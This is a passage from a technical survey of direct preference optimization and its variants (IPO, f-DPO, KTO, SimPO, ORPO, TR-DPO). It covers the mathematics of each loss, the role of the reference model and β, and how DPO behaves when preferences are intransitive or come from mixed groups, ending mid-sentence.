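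This can be turned into a loss on labelled pairs. At the optimum, the difference in log-ratios between y and y′ equals (w(y) − w(y′))/β. The win rates are unknown, so the policy can't be fitted to that target directly by least squares. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the target can be replaced with 1/β if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y′. This simpler target has the wrong average on any one pair, but the errors cancel when summed over all pairs, because the difference in log-ratios is a function of y minus the same function of y′, and both responses are independent draws from μ. The two squared losses therefore differ only by a constant.

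Each labelled pair can enter this loss twice. In the order (y_w, y_l) its target is 1/β. In the order (y_l, y_w) its target is 0, and reversing the order only flips the sign of the difference. The difference in log-ratios is thus fitted to both 1/β and 0, and the best compromise is halfway between them. Up to a constant, the loss is

(log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))².

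At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 148. Multiplying the loss by β² gives (m − 1/2)², the form used in the table and in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). This doesn't change the minimizer, but at β = 0.1 it makes the gradients a hundred times smaller, which matters when choosing a learning rate. Tang and colleagues set the target at 1 instead of 1/2, so their β must be twice as large to give the same policy.

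With unlimited data, IPO therefore estimates win rates against μ. In the earlier example, where responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the win rates are 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76 if μ is the reference model and judges follow Bradley-Terry.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| IPO, β = 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

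Dividing β by four brings IPO close to DPO, but not all the way, because win rates compress large differences in quality.

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, but its ideal policy depends on μ even when Bradley-Terry holds, whereas DPO's does not. For example, the win rates of C and B differ by 0.16 if 90% of the comparison responses are A, and by 0.23 if 90% are C. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that the order of the win rates is the same for every μ if, among any three responses, judges prefer the first-ranked to the third at least as strongly as the first to the second or the second to the third. Bradley-Terry preferences meet this condition. If preferences only have a consistent ranking, changing μ can move the best response to second-to-last place.

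*Differential Voting* (2026) argues that when judges disagree, a loss function amounts to a voting rule. Different rules can select different responses from the same votes.

### Changing the divergence

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences:

D_f(π || π_ref) = sum over y of π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), with f(1) = 0.

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the usual KL penalty. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ask in *Beyond Reverse KL* which other choices of f still allow a DPO-style loss.

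To derive one, maximize E[r(x,y)] − β D_f(π || π_ref) over all distributions. If every response keeps some probability, setting the derivative to zero gives

r(x,y) = β f′(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ(x),

where λ(x) is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels as β log Z(x) did. The resulting f-DPO loss is DPO's loss with f′ in place of the logarithm:

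−log σ(β f′(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β f′(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

For the KL penalty, f′(t) = log t + 1, and the 1 cancels too.

The derivation fails if the optimal policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero. The rule that probabilities can't be negative then adds a second multiplier, which differs between responses and does not cancel. The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = (t − 1)², has this problem. In the example with β = 0.2, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C are 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and they stay the same for any reward for A up to 0.6. No formula could recover A's reward from that policy. (Adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, rather than replacing the penalty, avoids the problem.)

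Wang and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring f to be convex and f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that when f is smooth for t > 0 and f′ has a limit at zero, possibly infinite, the substitution is valid if and only if f′(t) → −∞ as t → 0. Under this condition, the penalty for removing the last bit of probability from a response outweighs any finite reward, so every response keeps some probability. The function does not have to be convex. Their example, the nonconvex f(t) = (log t)²/2, gives a loss like DPO's in which the effective β grows as a response becomes less likely.

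| Divergence | f′(t) | Limit at zero | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π \|\| π_ref) | log t + 1 | −∞ | yes |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref \|\| π) | −1/t | −∞ | yes |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2t/(1 + t)) | −∞ | yes |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | −2 | no |
| Total variation | −1/2 below t = 1, 1/2 above | −1/2 | no |

With unlimited data, every valid f-DPO loss recovers the same Bradley-Terry reward differences, but each converts them into a different policy because each uses a different penalty. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) contrasts this with its own family of losses, all of which keep DPO's ideal policy.

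Replacing the usual KL penalty with forward KL can change the policy substantially. At β = 0.1 in the running example, the usual penalty leaves A with a probability of about five in a billion, while forward KL leaves it with 2.5%. Forward KL heavily penalizes giving very low probability to anything the reference model would have generated, so one would expect it to produce more varied responses.

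Wang and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on Anthropic's dialogue data with different divergence penalties. The model ranked 67.2% of test pairs correctly with the usual KL penalty, 66.8% with Jensen-Shannon and 54.3% with forward KL. Entropy, a measure of diversity, rose from 12.25 with the usual KL penalty to 13.01 with forward KL. An accuracy of 54.3% is close to guessing, so the forward KL model had learned little about the preferences. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since the same β can be a much stronger penalty under one divergence than under another.

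### Labels without pairs

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *KTO*, trains on such labels. It takes its shape from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Write a for the response's log-ratio and z₀ for the reference point. With equal weights on the two kinds of label, the loss is

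1 − σ(β(a − z₀)) for a desirable response, and 1 − σ(β(z₀ − a)) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. If training raises the log-ratios of good responses in a way that also changes the policy's other outputs, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Sampling from the policy to compute z₀ would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues pair each prompt with the response to another prompt in the batch, average the log-ratios, and set z₀ to zero if the average is negative. They do not backpropagate through z₀.

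KTO estimates less than DPO does. If a fraction q of judges would approve of a response with log-ratio a, the expected loss for a fixed z₀ is q + (1 − 2q)σ(β(a − z₀)). This loss always decreases as a rises if q is above one half, and as a falls if q is below one half. No finite log-ratio minimizes it in either case, so the minimum doesn't distinguish an approval rate of 60% from one of 90%. With unlimited data, KTO therefore identifies which responses most judges approve of, but how much each log-ratio changes depends on competition between responses and on when training stops.

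Ethayarajh and colleagues criticize DPO because its ideal policy can favour the response that a minority prefers. This happens when the reference model strongly favours that response. At β = 1, for example, a 73% majority multiplies the odds of its preferred response by 2.7, which is not enough to overturn reference odds of four to one against it. But this results from the KL penalty, and a developer who dislikes it can lower β.

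In the paper that introduced it, KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters when each preference pair was split into one desirable and one undesirable example. Switching from DPO to KTO raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. With another model of that size, KTO still outperformed DPO after 90% of the desirable examples were discarded and the rest reweighted.

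### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, and developers usually discard pairs of responses that a judge finds equally good. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace Bradley-Terry with two older models that give ties a probability.

In the Rao-Kupper model, judges can't perceive differences below a threshold α. If the margin is m, the chosen response wins with probability σ(m − α), the rejected one wins with probability σ(−m − α), and otherwise they tie. With α = log 3, two equally good responses tie half the time. The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In both models, a tied pair pulls the margin towards zero, while a pair with a winner pushes it up. If the tie model is correct, the margins converge to the true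 reward differences, as they do for DPO under Bradley-Terry.

Whether discarding ties biases DPO's estimate of the margin depends on which of the two models holds. Under the Davidson model, the odds of winning against losing are e^m whether or not ties are possible, so DPO on the remaining pairs still estimates the right margin. Under the Rao-Kupper model, DPO overestimates it. With a true margin of 1 and α = log 3, the better response wins 48% of comparisons, loses 11% and ties the rest. It therefore wins 81% of the decided comparisons, from which DPO would estimate a margin of 1.47.

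Chen, Yang and colleagues tested the idea on translation and summarization. They built near-ties, for instance by pairing the two translations of a sentence with the closest quality scores. Adding these pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response marked as chosen, lowered performance, but adding them as explicit ties for either of the new models did not. In all cases the near-ties kept the policy closer to the reference model, as expected, because the ideal margin for such pairs is about zero.

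### Does the choice matter in practice?

The theory predicts that losses will give different results at the same β and more similar results when β is chosen separately for each. Tang and colleagues tested this on summarization with six losses and many values of β, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth for quality. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL divergences. The squared losses peaked at a β of about 1 in the paper's notation (0.5 for IPO as defined above), and most others at about 10.

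In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on pairs from GSM8K with DPO and 19 variants, five times each. None of the variants was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of tests. SimPO, which drops the reference model and normalizes for length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. Li estimates that the choice of loss function changes results by about 1 point, compared with about 9 for the choice between online and offline training and about 50 for model size.

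The figure of 1 point is probably too precise. DPO's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected in five runs. In a separate comparison with three runs each, IPO averaged 52.2%, KTO 51.2% and DPO 49.1%. All the losses also used β = 0.1 and the same learning rate, although Tang and colleagues' results suggest that each needs its own β. The experiment therefore shows the effect of changing the loss without retuning anything else.

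The ranking also changed at 7 billion parameters, where SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%) and KTO (80.2%). Some of these differences reflect formatting, since the test counts a correct answer only if the model presents it in the expected way. On tasks outside the training data, the choice of method made little difference. Across five methods at 1.5 billion parameters, scores on a harder mathematics benchmark differed by only 0.54 points.

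Papers that introduce a new loss often report larger gains over DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a gain of about 6 points for its own method on Llama-3-8B. In the same experiments, many earlier variants fail to beat DPO, including KTO, which had beaten DPO in the paper that introduced it. Researchers probably tune a new method more carefully than its baselines.

Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings and found that DPO's results depend strongly on β and the learning rate. The settings with the lowest loss on held-out pairs were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. A fair comparison of two losses therefore requires tuning each one separately for the model, data and benchmark used, and few published comparisons do this.

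## What the frozen reference model does

DPO scores a response by how much its log-probability under the policy differs from its log-probability under the reference model. A policy can therefore fit the preference labels perfectly and still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, if the reference model made the rejected response more likely by a large enough margin. Researchers have argued since 2024 about how often this happens and whether it is a fault.

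### Relative and absolute preference

Let δ be the log-odds of the chosen response against the rejected one under a policy, log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x), and let δ_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. DPO's margin is β(δ − δ_ref). At the optimum the margin equals the true reward difference Δr, so

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

The ideal policy's log-ratio δ* starts from the reference model's value, δ_ref, and shifts by Δr/β. Suppose δ_ref = −4, so the reference model makes the rejected response 55 times as likely as the chosen one, and Δr = 1, so 73% of judges prefer the chosen one. At β = 0.5 the shift is 2 and δ* = −2, so the ideal policy still makes the rejected response 7 times as likely. At β = 0.1 the shift is 10 and δ* = +6, which makes the chosen response 400 times as likely. The chosen response becomes the more likely one when β drops below 0.25.

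The policy at δ = −2 fits the data exactly. Its margin is 1, which matches the 73% of judges.

Measuring the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference model is more useful than measuring the log-probability alone, which depends heavily on the response's length and on how common its wording is. The policy and the reference model share most of this baseline, so it largely cancels in the log-ratio.

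### Ranking accuracy

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of trained models, which is the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. This differs from the accuracy of the implicit reward, which compares log-ratios. They consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users sample from the policy, not the log-ratio, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality.

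Accuracy on common preference datasets was mostly below 60% for four models after preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, and the DPO versions of Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 7B. On the AlpacaFarm validation set it was 40–42%, worse than guessing. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length raised it to 53–54%, so the low accuracy is partly due to chosen responses tending to be longer.

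AlpacaFarm records how several judges voted on each pair, so Chen, Malladi and colleagues could estimate Δr from the votes and use the identity above to compute the accuracy of an ideal policy. The median accuracy over a range of β was 93–99%, more than 50 points above what the models achieved. The ideal accuracy is probably too high. A unanimous vote implies an infinite reward difference, which they replaced with a large finite one, so the calculation treats a preference as nearly certain whenever a few judges happen to agree.

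DPO training stops well short of the optimum. One study ran DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. When the Pythia model reached its lowest validation loss, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The loss fell mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

A policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most log(1 + exp(βδ_ref)), where δ_ref is the reference model's log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. At β = 0.1, a pair with δ_ref = −4 becomes correctly ranked when its loss falls to 0.51, but a pair with δ_ref = −40 does so only at 0.018. Gaps as large as 40 are common between long responses.

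It is less clear that wrong rankings do harm. Early in training, the Pythia model's ranking accuracy and its win rate (how often a judge prefers its answers to a baseline's) rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. A policy will almost never generate either of two long responses word for word, so how it ranks them is weak evidence of what it will write.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking accuracy of 55.9% for Llama-3-8B after DPO. In the same paper, a stronger reference model, already trained on preferences, still ranked about 45% of the training pairs wrongly.

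### Is DPO equivalent to RLHF only when the reference is good?

Yang and colleagues build a larger claim on the same identity. They argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the ideal policy ranks every pair in the dataset correctly, which requires

δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair.

In the example, β = 0.1 meets this condition and β = 0.5 violates it. They argue that DPO's derivation tacitly assumes this condition when it substitutes the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry model. They say that when the condition fails, RLHF still trades reward against KL divergence, while DPO only maximizes improvement over the reference. DPO training can then get stuck in the "undesirable solution space", the policies with δ_ref < δ < 0, which improve on the reference model but still rank the pair wrongly.

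They find that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The standard deviation of δ_ref is 47, while the average Δr/β is only 0.2. That average implies a Δr of 0.02, at which judges would pick the chosen response 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If Δr were 1 for every pair, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition, assuming δ_ref roughly follows a bell curve.

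The condition accurately describes when the ideal policy ranks a pair correctly, but the equivalence of DPO and RLHF does not depend on it. The substitution into Bradley-Terry uses only the difference δ* − δ_ref, which equals Δr/β whether δ* is positive or negative. The paper's own appendices acknowledge that the substitution holds for any sign of δ*, and that RLHF also ends up preferring the rejected response when δ* is negative. Another appendix derives the same optimum for DPO as for RLHF without using the condition. In the example with β = 0.5, the target for both methods is δ = −2.

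The theorem reaches the opposite conclusion because its proof changes the labels halfway through. The half that shows equivalence uses Bradley-Terry labels, so 27% of the labels in the example favour the other response. The half meant to disprove equivalence shows that raising δ slightly from RLHF's optimum lowers the DPO loss, but only on the labels that favour y_w. Raising δ from −2 to 0 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.31 to 0.13, but increases it on the remaining 27% from 1.31 to 2.13, so the average rises from 0.58 to 0.66. This half also never uses the violated condition, so if it were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF differ on every pair.

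DPO can differ from training with a separate reward model when each pair has only one label. No finite reward difference minimizes DPO's loss on such a pair, whereas a reward model that generalizes across pairs may assign a moderate one. This gap between the methods comes from missing labels, and it also affects pairs that the reference model ranks correctly.

The claim about vanishing gradients is more accurate, although Yang and colleagues overstate it. The gradient's weight on a pair starts at 0.5 however negative δ_ref is, and falls to σ(βδ_ref) by the time δ reaches zero. At β = 0.1 this is 0.40 for δ_ref = −4, so training hardly slows. For δ_ref = −47 it is 0.009, and an ordinary training run is unlikely to flip such a pair. Training there is slow but doesn't get stuck, since the loss is convex in δ and has no flat spot short of its minimum. If the minimum itself lies below zero, stopping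 there is optimal under the KL-penalized objective.

The remaining objection is that, under that objective, a bad reference model can outweigh the judges' preferences. This applies to RLHF as much as to DPO.

### Correcting the reference's mistakes

To prevent this, Yang and colleagues add a term γE[δ] to the RLHF objective, which rewards the policy directly for putting chosen responses first. The resulting loss, constrained preference optimization, is DPO's with an extra required margin:

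−log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The paper proves that a large enough γ makes δ positive on every pair in the dataset. No policy can achieve this if the judges disagree and the same two responses appear in both orders.

The formula also has a scale problem. If the tokens of a 200-token response have a geometric mean probability of 0.6, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.25, the required margin would exceed 10⁴³. Every pair would then have a weight of 1, and the reference model would not affect the gradient. The experiments presumably used a rescaled margin.

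In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, with a correction for length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 26.6% of these comparisons when trained with the new loss, 25.1% with DPO and 25.9% with SimPO. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult prompts, it scored 32.6% with the new loss, 28.9% with DPO and 30.0% with SimPO, and the margin of error was about two points.

The gap between DPO and the new loss was much larger with a deliberately bad reference model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20–40% of the data and used the result as both the starting point and the reference. DPO then scored 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, and the new loss scored 24–28%. This is good evidence that a bad reference hurts DPO's performance, but the experiment does not test the equivalence claim because it includes no RLHF run.

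Yuan and colleagues propose a simpler correction, replacing δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative. They call DPO's problem "premature satisfaction", meaning that the gradient fades while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Their example has δ_ref = −3, δ = −1 and a gradient weight of 0.12, but it uses β = 1. At β = 0.1 the weight would be 0.45.

Clipping breaks the exact link to rewards. In the running example at β = 0.5, labels favoring the chosen response would use a reference of 0, while labels favoring the other response would keep the original reference. The policy would settle at δ = 1.3, compared with −2 for DPO and 2 for a reference model neutral on this pair. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that clipping also removes a safeguard when a label is wrong and the reference model is right.

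Their full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 with two Llama-3 models. Besides clipping, it used a better reference model and a fixed extra margin, and without these the lead was 4.7 points. In a run with the same settings as DPO, clipping alone raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4% and won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Yang and colleagues also tried clipping and found it 10 points worse than their own loss, but they do not report DPO's score from the same judge.

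*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) keeps DPO's loss and adds a penalty on the reference model's most likely answer. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one.

### Choosing β

Lowering β is the most direct way to overcome a bad reference model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with five values of β.

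| β | Implicit reward ranks correctly | Policy ranks correctly | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.3 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The implicit reward is about equally accurate at every β, while the policy's ranking accuracy rises by 21 points as β falls, as the identity predicts. However, the best answers come from β = 0.01, which is not the setting with the best rankings. With Tülu 2 7B, the best β was 0.02, and at 0.005 the model produced degenerate text. Both optima are well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 used.

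Liu and colleagues traced the damage at low β to individual tokens. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it does not prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability on average, and it lost more at smaller β, which made the answers longer. The best β is so close to the point of collapse that developers have to search for it. *β-DPO* (2024) instead adjusts β during training.

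### Stronger and moving references

The reference model can differ from the model that training starts from. Liu and colleagues tried two stronger references. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, their Mistral model's score rose from 16.3 to 20.3, but with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much better model, it fell to 15.4. The pattern reversed for Tülu 2, which derives from Llama 2. The Llama 3 reference raised its score from 10.5 to 11.2, and the Mistral reference lowered it to 7.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that a reference model must resemble the model in training, but results from two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

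In both successful cases, the best β was 1, far higher than before. This may be because, by the identity, a large β keeps δ* close to δ_ref. The policy then learns to copy the reference model's odds on each pair, which is worthwhile only if those odds are good. The Mistral model scored 20.3, just below its reference model's 20.6.

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference during training. A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps, while a soft update moves the reference's parameters part of the way toward the policy's. After a hard update, every pair's margin returns to zero and its gradient weight to 0.5, so training resumes on pairs where it had stalled.

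Updating the reference also weakens the KL penalty. If each round reached its optimum, every update would add another Δr/β to δ. In the example at β = 0.5, δ would go from −4 to −2, then to 0, then to +2. After k rounds, the policy would match the one ordinary DPO reaches with β/k. In practice, updates happen before the policy reaches the optimum, so this is only a guide, but it suggests comparing TR-DPO with DPO at a lower β. In the experiments of Yuan and colleagues, who chose β from only 0.1 and 0.01, TR-DPO scored 31.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 24.3% for DPO.

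A moving reference can drift too far. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) applied DPO to image generators and updated the reference every 32 steps. The reference gradually lost its ability to generate good images and stopped restraining the model being trained, which then degenerated too. The paper proposes limiting how far the reference may move from the original model.

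### Dropping the reference

Without a reference model, the implicit reward becomes β log π(y|x) and the identity becomes δ* = Δr/β, so the ideal policy always ranks the two responses as most judges do. Liu and colleagues prove that removing the reference corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the policy's entropy. In effect, the reference is a uniform distribution over all strings.

A uniform distribution is a terrible reference model for text, because nearly all strings are gibberish. At β = 0.1, a good 100-token response would be as likely as all other 100-token strings combined only if its reward were 108 higher than theirs. Reference-free training works because it starts from a fluent model and stops early, so the starting weights partly replace the reference model.

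In the Mistral experiment, this objective scored 12.8, compared with 16.3 for DPO, even though its ranking accuracy was higher (70% against 61%). Its answers were twice as long. The best β was 100, at which the theoretical optimum is close to random text. Liu and colleagues suggest that higher entropy prevents degeneration. A simpler explanation may be that at such a large β the logistic loss acts like a hinge and has almost no further effect once the chosen response scores slightly higher than the rejected one.

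Successful reference-free methods add some other restraint. *SimPO* (2024) uses the average log-probability per token and requires a target margin γ:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The average removes the crudest effect of length, which the reference model would otherwise cancel. The target margin makes SimPO overestimate reward differences. If 73% of judges prefer the first response and γ = 1, the two scores settle 1.65 apart, not 1.

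*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) credits SimPO with matching the training reward to the likelihood used in generation. This is strictly true only for responses of equal length. A 100-token response with a log-probability of −100 is far more likely than a 200-token response with −160, but SimPO scores the longer one higher because its average log-probability per token is −0.8 instead of −1.

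*ORPO* (2024) combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. The supervised term raises the probability of the chosen response, and a second term compares the two responses' odds, P/(1 − P), where P is the length-normalized probability. If P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the log-odds differ by 0.41 and the log-probabilities by only 0.18. The same gap in P therefore lowers the loss more when the term uses odds, so the loss does not have to suppress the rejected response as strongly. *ORPO* argues that this matters because the model has not yet adapted to the domain. *RainbowPO* (2024) proves an inequality that links ORPO's preference term to SimPO's loss, since both depend on length-normalized probabilities.

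Methods that drop the reference model have had mixed results against DPO. SimPO beat DPO by 3 to 6 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four main settings that Yuan and colleagues tested, but it did poorly in Li's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. ORPO scored 14.7 in a setting comparable to the Mistral experiment, which is higher than DPO's score at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, ORPO scored 17.3% and DPO scored 25.1%.

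Memory is a weak reason to drop the reference, since the developer can run it separately from training, as a footnote in *SimPO* acknowledges.

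## Preferences that no single score can represent

DPO's margin is the difference between two responses' implicit rewards, whichever reference model the developer picks. DPO can therefore fit only preferences that come from scoring each response and comparing the scores. If judges' preferences lack this structure, neither a larger network nor more labels will make the fit exact.

### The triangle condition

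Take three responses with scores s_A, s_B and s_C, and add up the differences around the triangle:

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0.

The score differences around a cycle of comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with A) sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these differences are the log-odds of the judges' choices, so the log-odds must also sum to zero.

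Suppose judges prefer A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.7. Each preference has log-odds of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so Bradley-Terry requires log-odds of 1.695 for A over C, or a probability of 0.845. If judges prefer A to C with probability 0.7, the observed log-odds are 0.847 below the required value. The preferences still contain no cycle, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. If all three pairs are equally common, the DPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have scores of 0.58, 0 and −0.58.

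| Pair | Judges | DPO's best fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| A over C | 0.70 | 0.76 |

DPO gets the order right but misestimates the strengths of the preferences, and a small β magnifies the error. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A against C by about 100,000, whereas fitting that pair alone would multiply them by 4,800.

### Cycles and mixed populations

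Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with a true cycle among three responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08. If the pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. DPO's ideal policy is then the reference model, even though judges have a clear preference on every pair.

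Consistent people can produce a cycle together. Suppose three annotators each follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Second annotator | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Third annotator | 3 | 0 | 6 |

The first and third prefer A to B with probability 0.95, and the second almost never does, so the pool prefers A to B with probability 0.64. By symmetry, it also prefers B to C and C to A with probability 0.64. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if majority preferences are transitive. Matching the probabilities as well is a stricter condition, and the 0.7 example does not meet it.

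When groups of people have different preferences, DPO can rank the wrong response first even if their combined preferences contain no cycle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. The first group gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward and wins 50.2% of comparisons with A. But when C's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from ranking B first to ranking A first.

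This happens because DPO ranks responses by their win rates against the other responses in the data. At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rate equals its observed one. The predicted win rate rises with the response's score, so scores and win rates give the same order. A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52% of the time, so extra comparisons with C favour A over B, and this would remain true with unlimited data.

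Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Of the four possible answers, the last had the highest average reward, but the third had the highest win rate. A modest change in how often each answer appeared changed the winner. They inferred the rewards from a choice model, so the example shows that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it does. They also prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average reward.

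Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, bound the resulting loss. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks the better of two responses with probability σ(k × the gap in utility), so a larger k means more decisive users. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

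(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

even with unlimited data. At k = 5 this is 2.5. The sigmoid flattens at large gaps, so a minority that cares intensely about a response adds little more to its win rate than one that cares moderately.

Without a KL limit, the distortion of DPO and RLHF is at least about k for large k, and at most the square of the bound above (6.4 at k = 5). With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k. In the example that proves this, most comparisons involve a response C that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted scores are good for comparisons with C but poor for A against B, the only choice the policy can effectively make. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth is possible when the reference model generates the pairs.

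Model judges also violate the assumption. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of GPT-4o's judgments of three long answers, 12.2% of Llama-4's and 15.3% of Gemini-2.5's. Some of these cycles are surely noise, since coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of complete triples.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) separates noise from structure by testing strong stochastic transitivity, the condition under which the order of IPO's win rates does not depend on which responses the developer samples. This condition is weaker than Bradley-Terry. The 0.7 example satisfies it, because judges prefer A to C as strongly as A to B or B to C, but does not fit Bradley-Terry. Every combination of model and dataset still violated strong stochastic transitivity significantly.

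### What the failure costs

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, separate this failure from limited networks and limited data. They treat DPO as a predictor of which response a judge will choose, with the sign of the margin m as its prediction. Contextual preference accuracy (CPA) is the probability that this prediction agrees with a new judgment, with half credit for ties. If η is the probability that judges prefer the first response,

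CPA = E[η · 1{m > 0} + (1 − η) · 1{m < 0} + ½ · 1{m = 0}],

where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The highest possible value is the average of max(η, 1 − η), which is 0.7 for the three pairs in the first example. DPO reaches it there, because it gets the order right.

Because the margin measures change since the reference, CPA measures how often training moves the odds towards the response that judges prefer. A policy can have a perfect CPA while giving the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, or while making both less likely. CPA also covers only the compared responses, which the policy may rarely write. In the Mistral experiment with five values of β, CPA on test data (the accuracy of the implicit reward) was highest at β = 0.005, where the answers were worst. Wills and colleagues therefore do not present CPA as a complete measure of quality.

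**The calibration inequality.** Let L be the population loss and L∗ the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including one that treats every pair separately. Then

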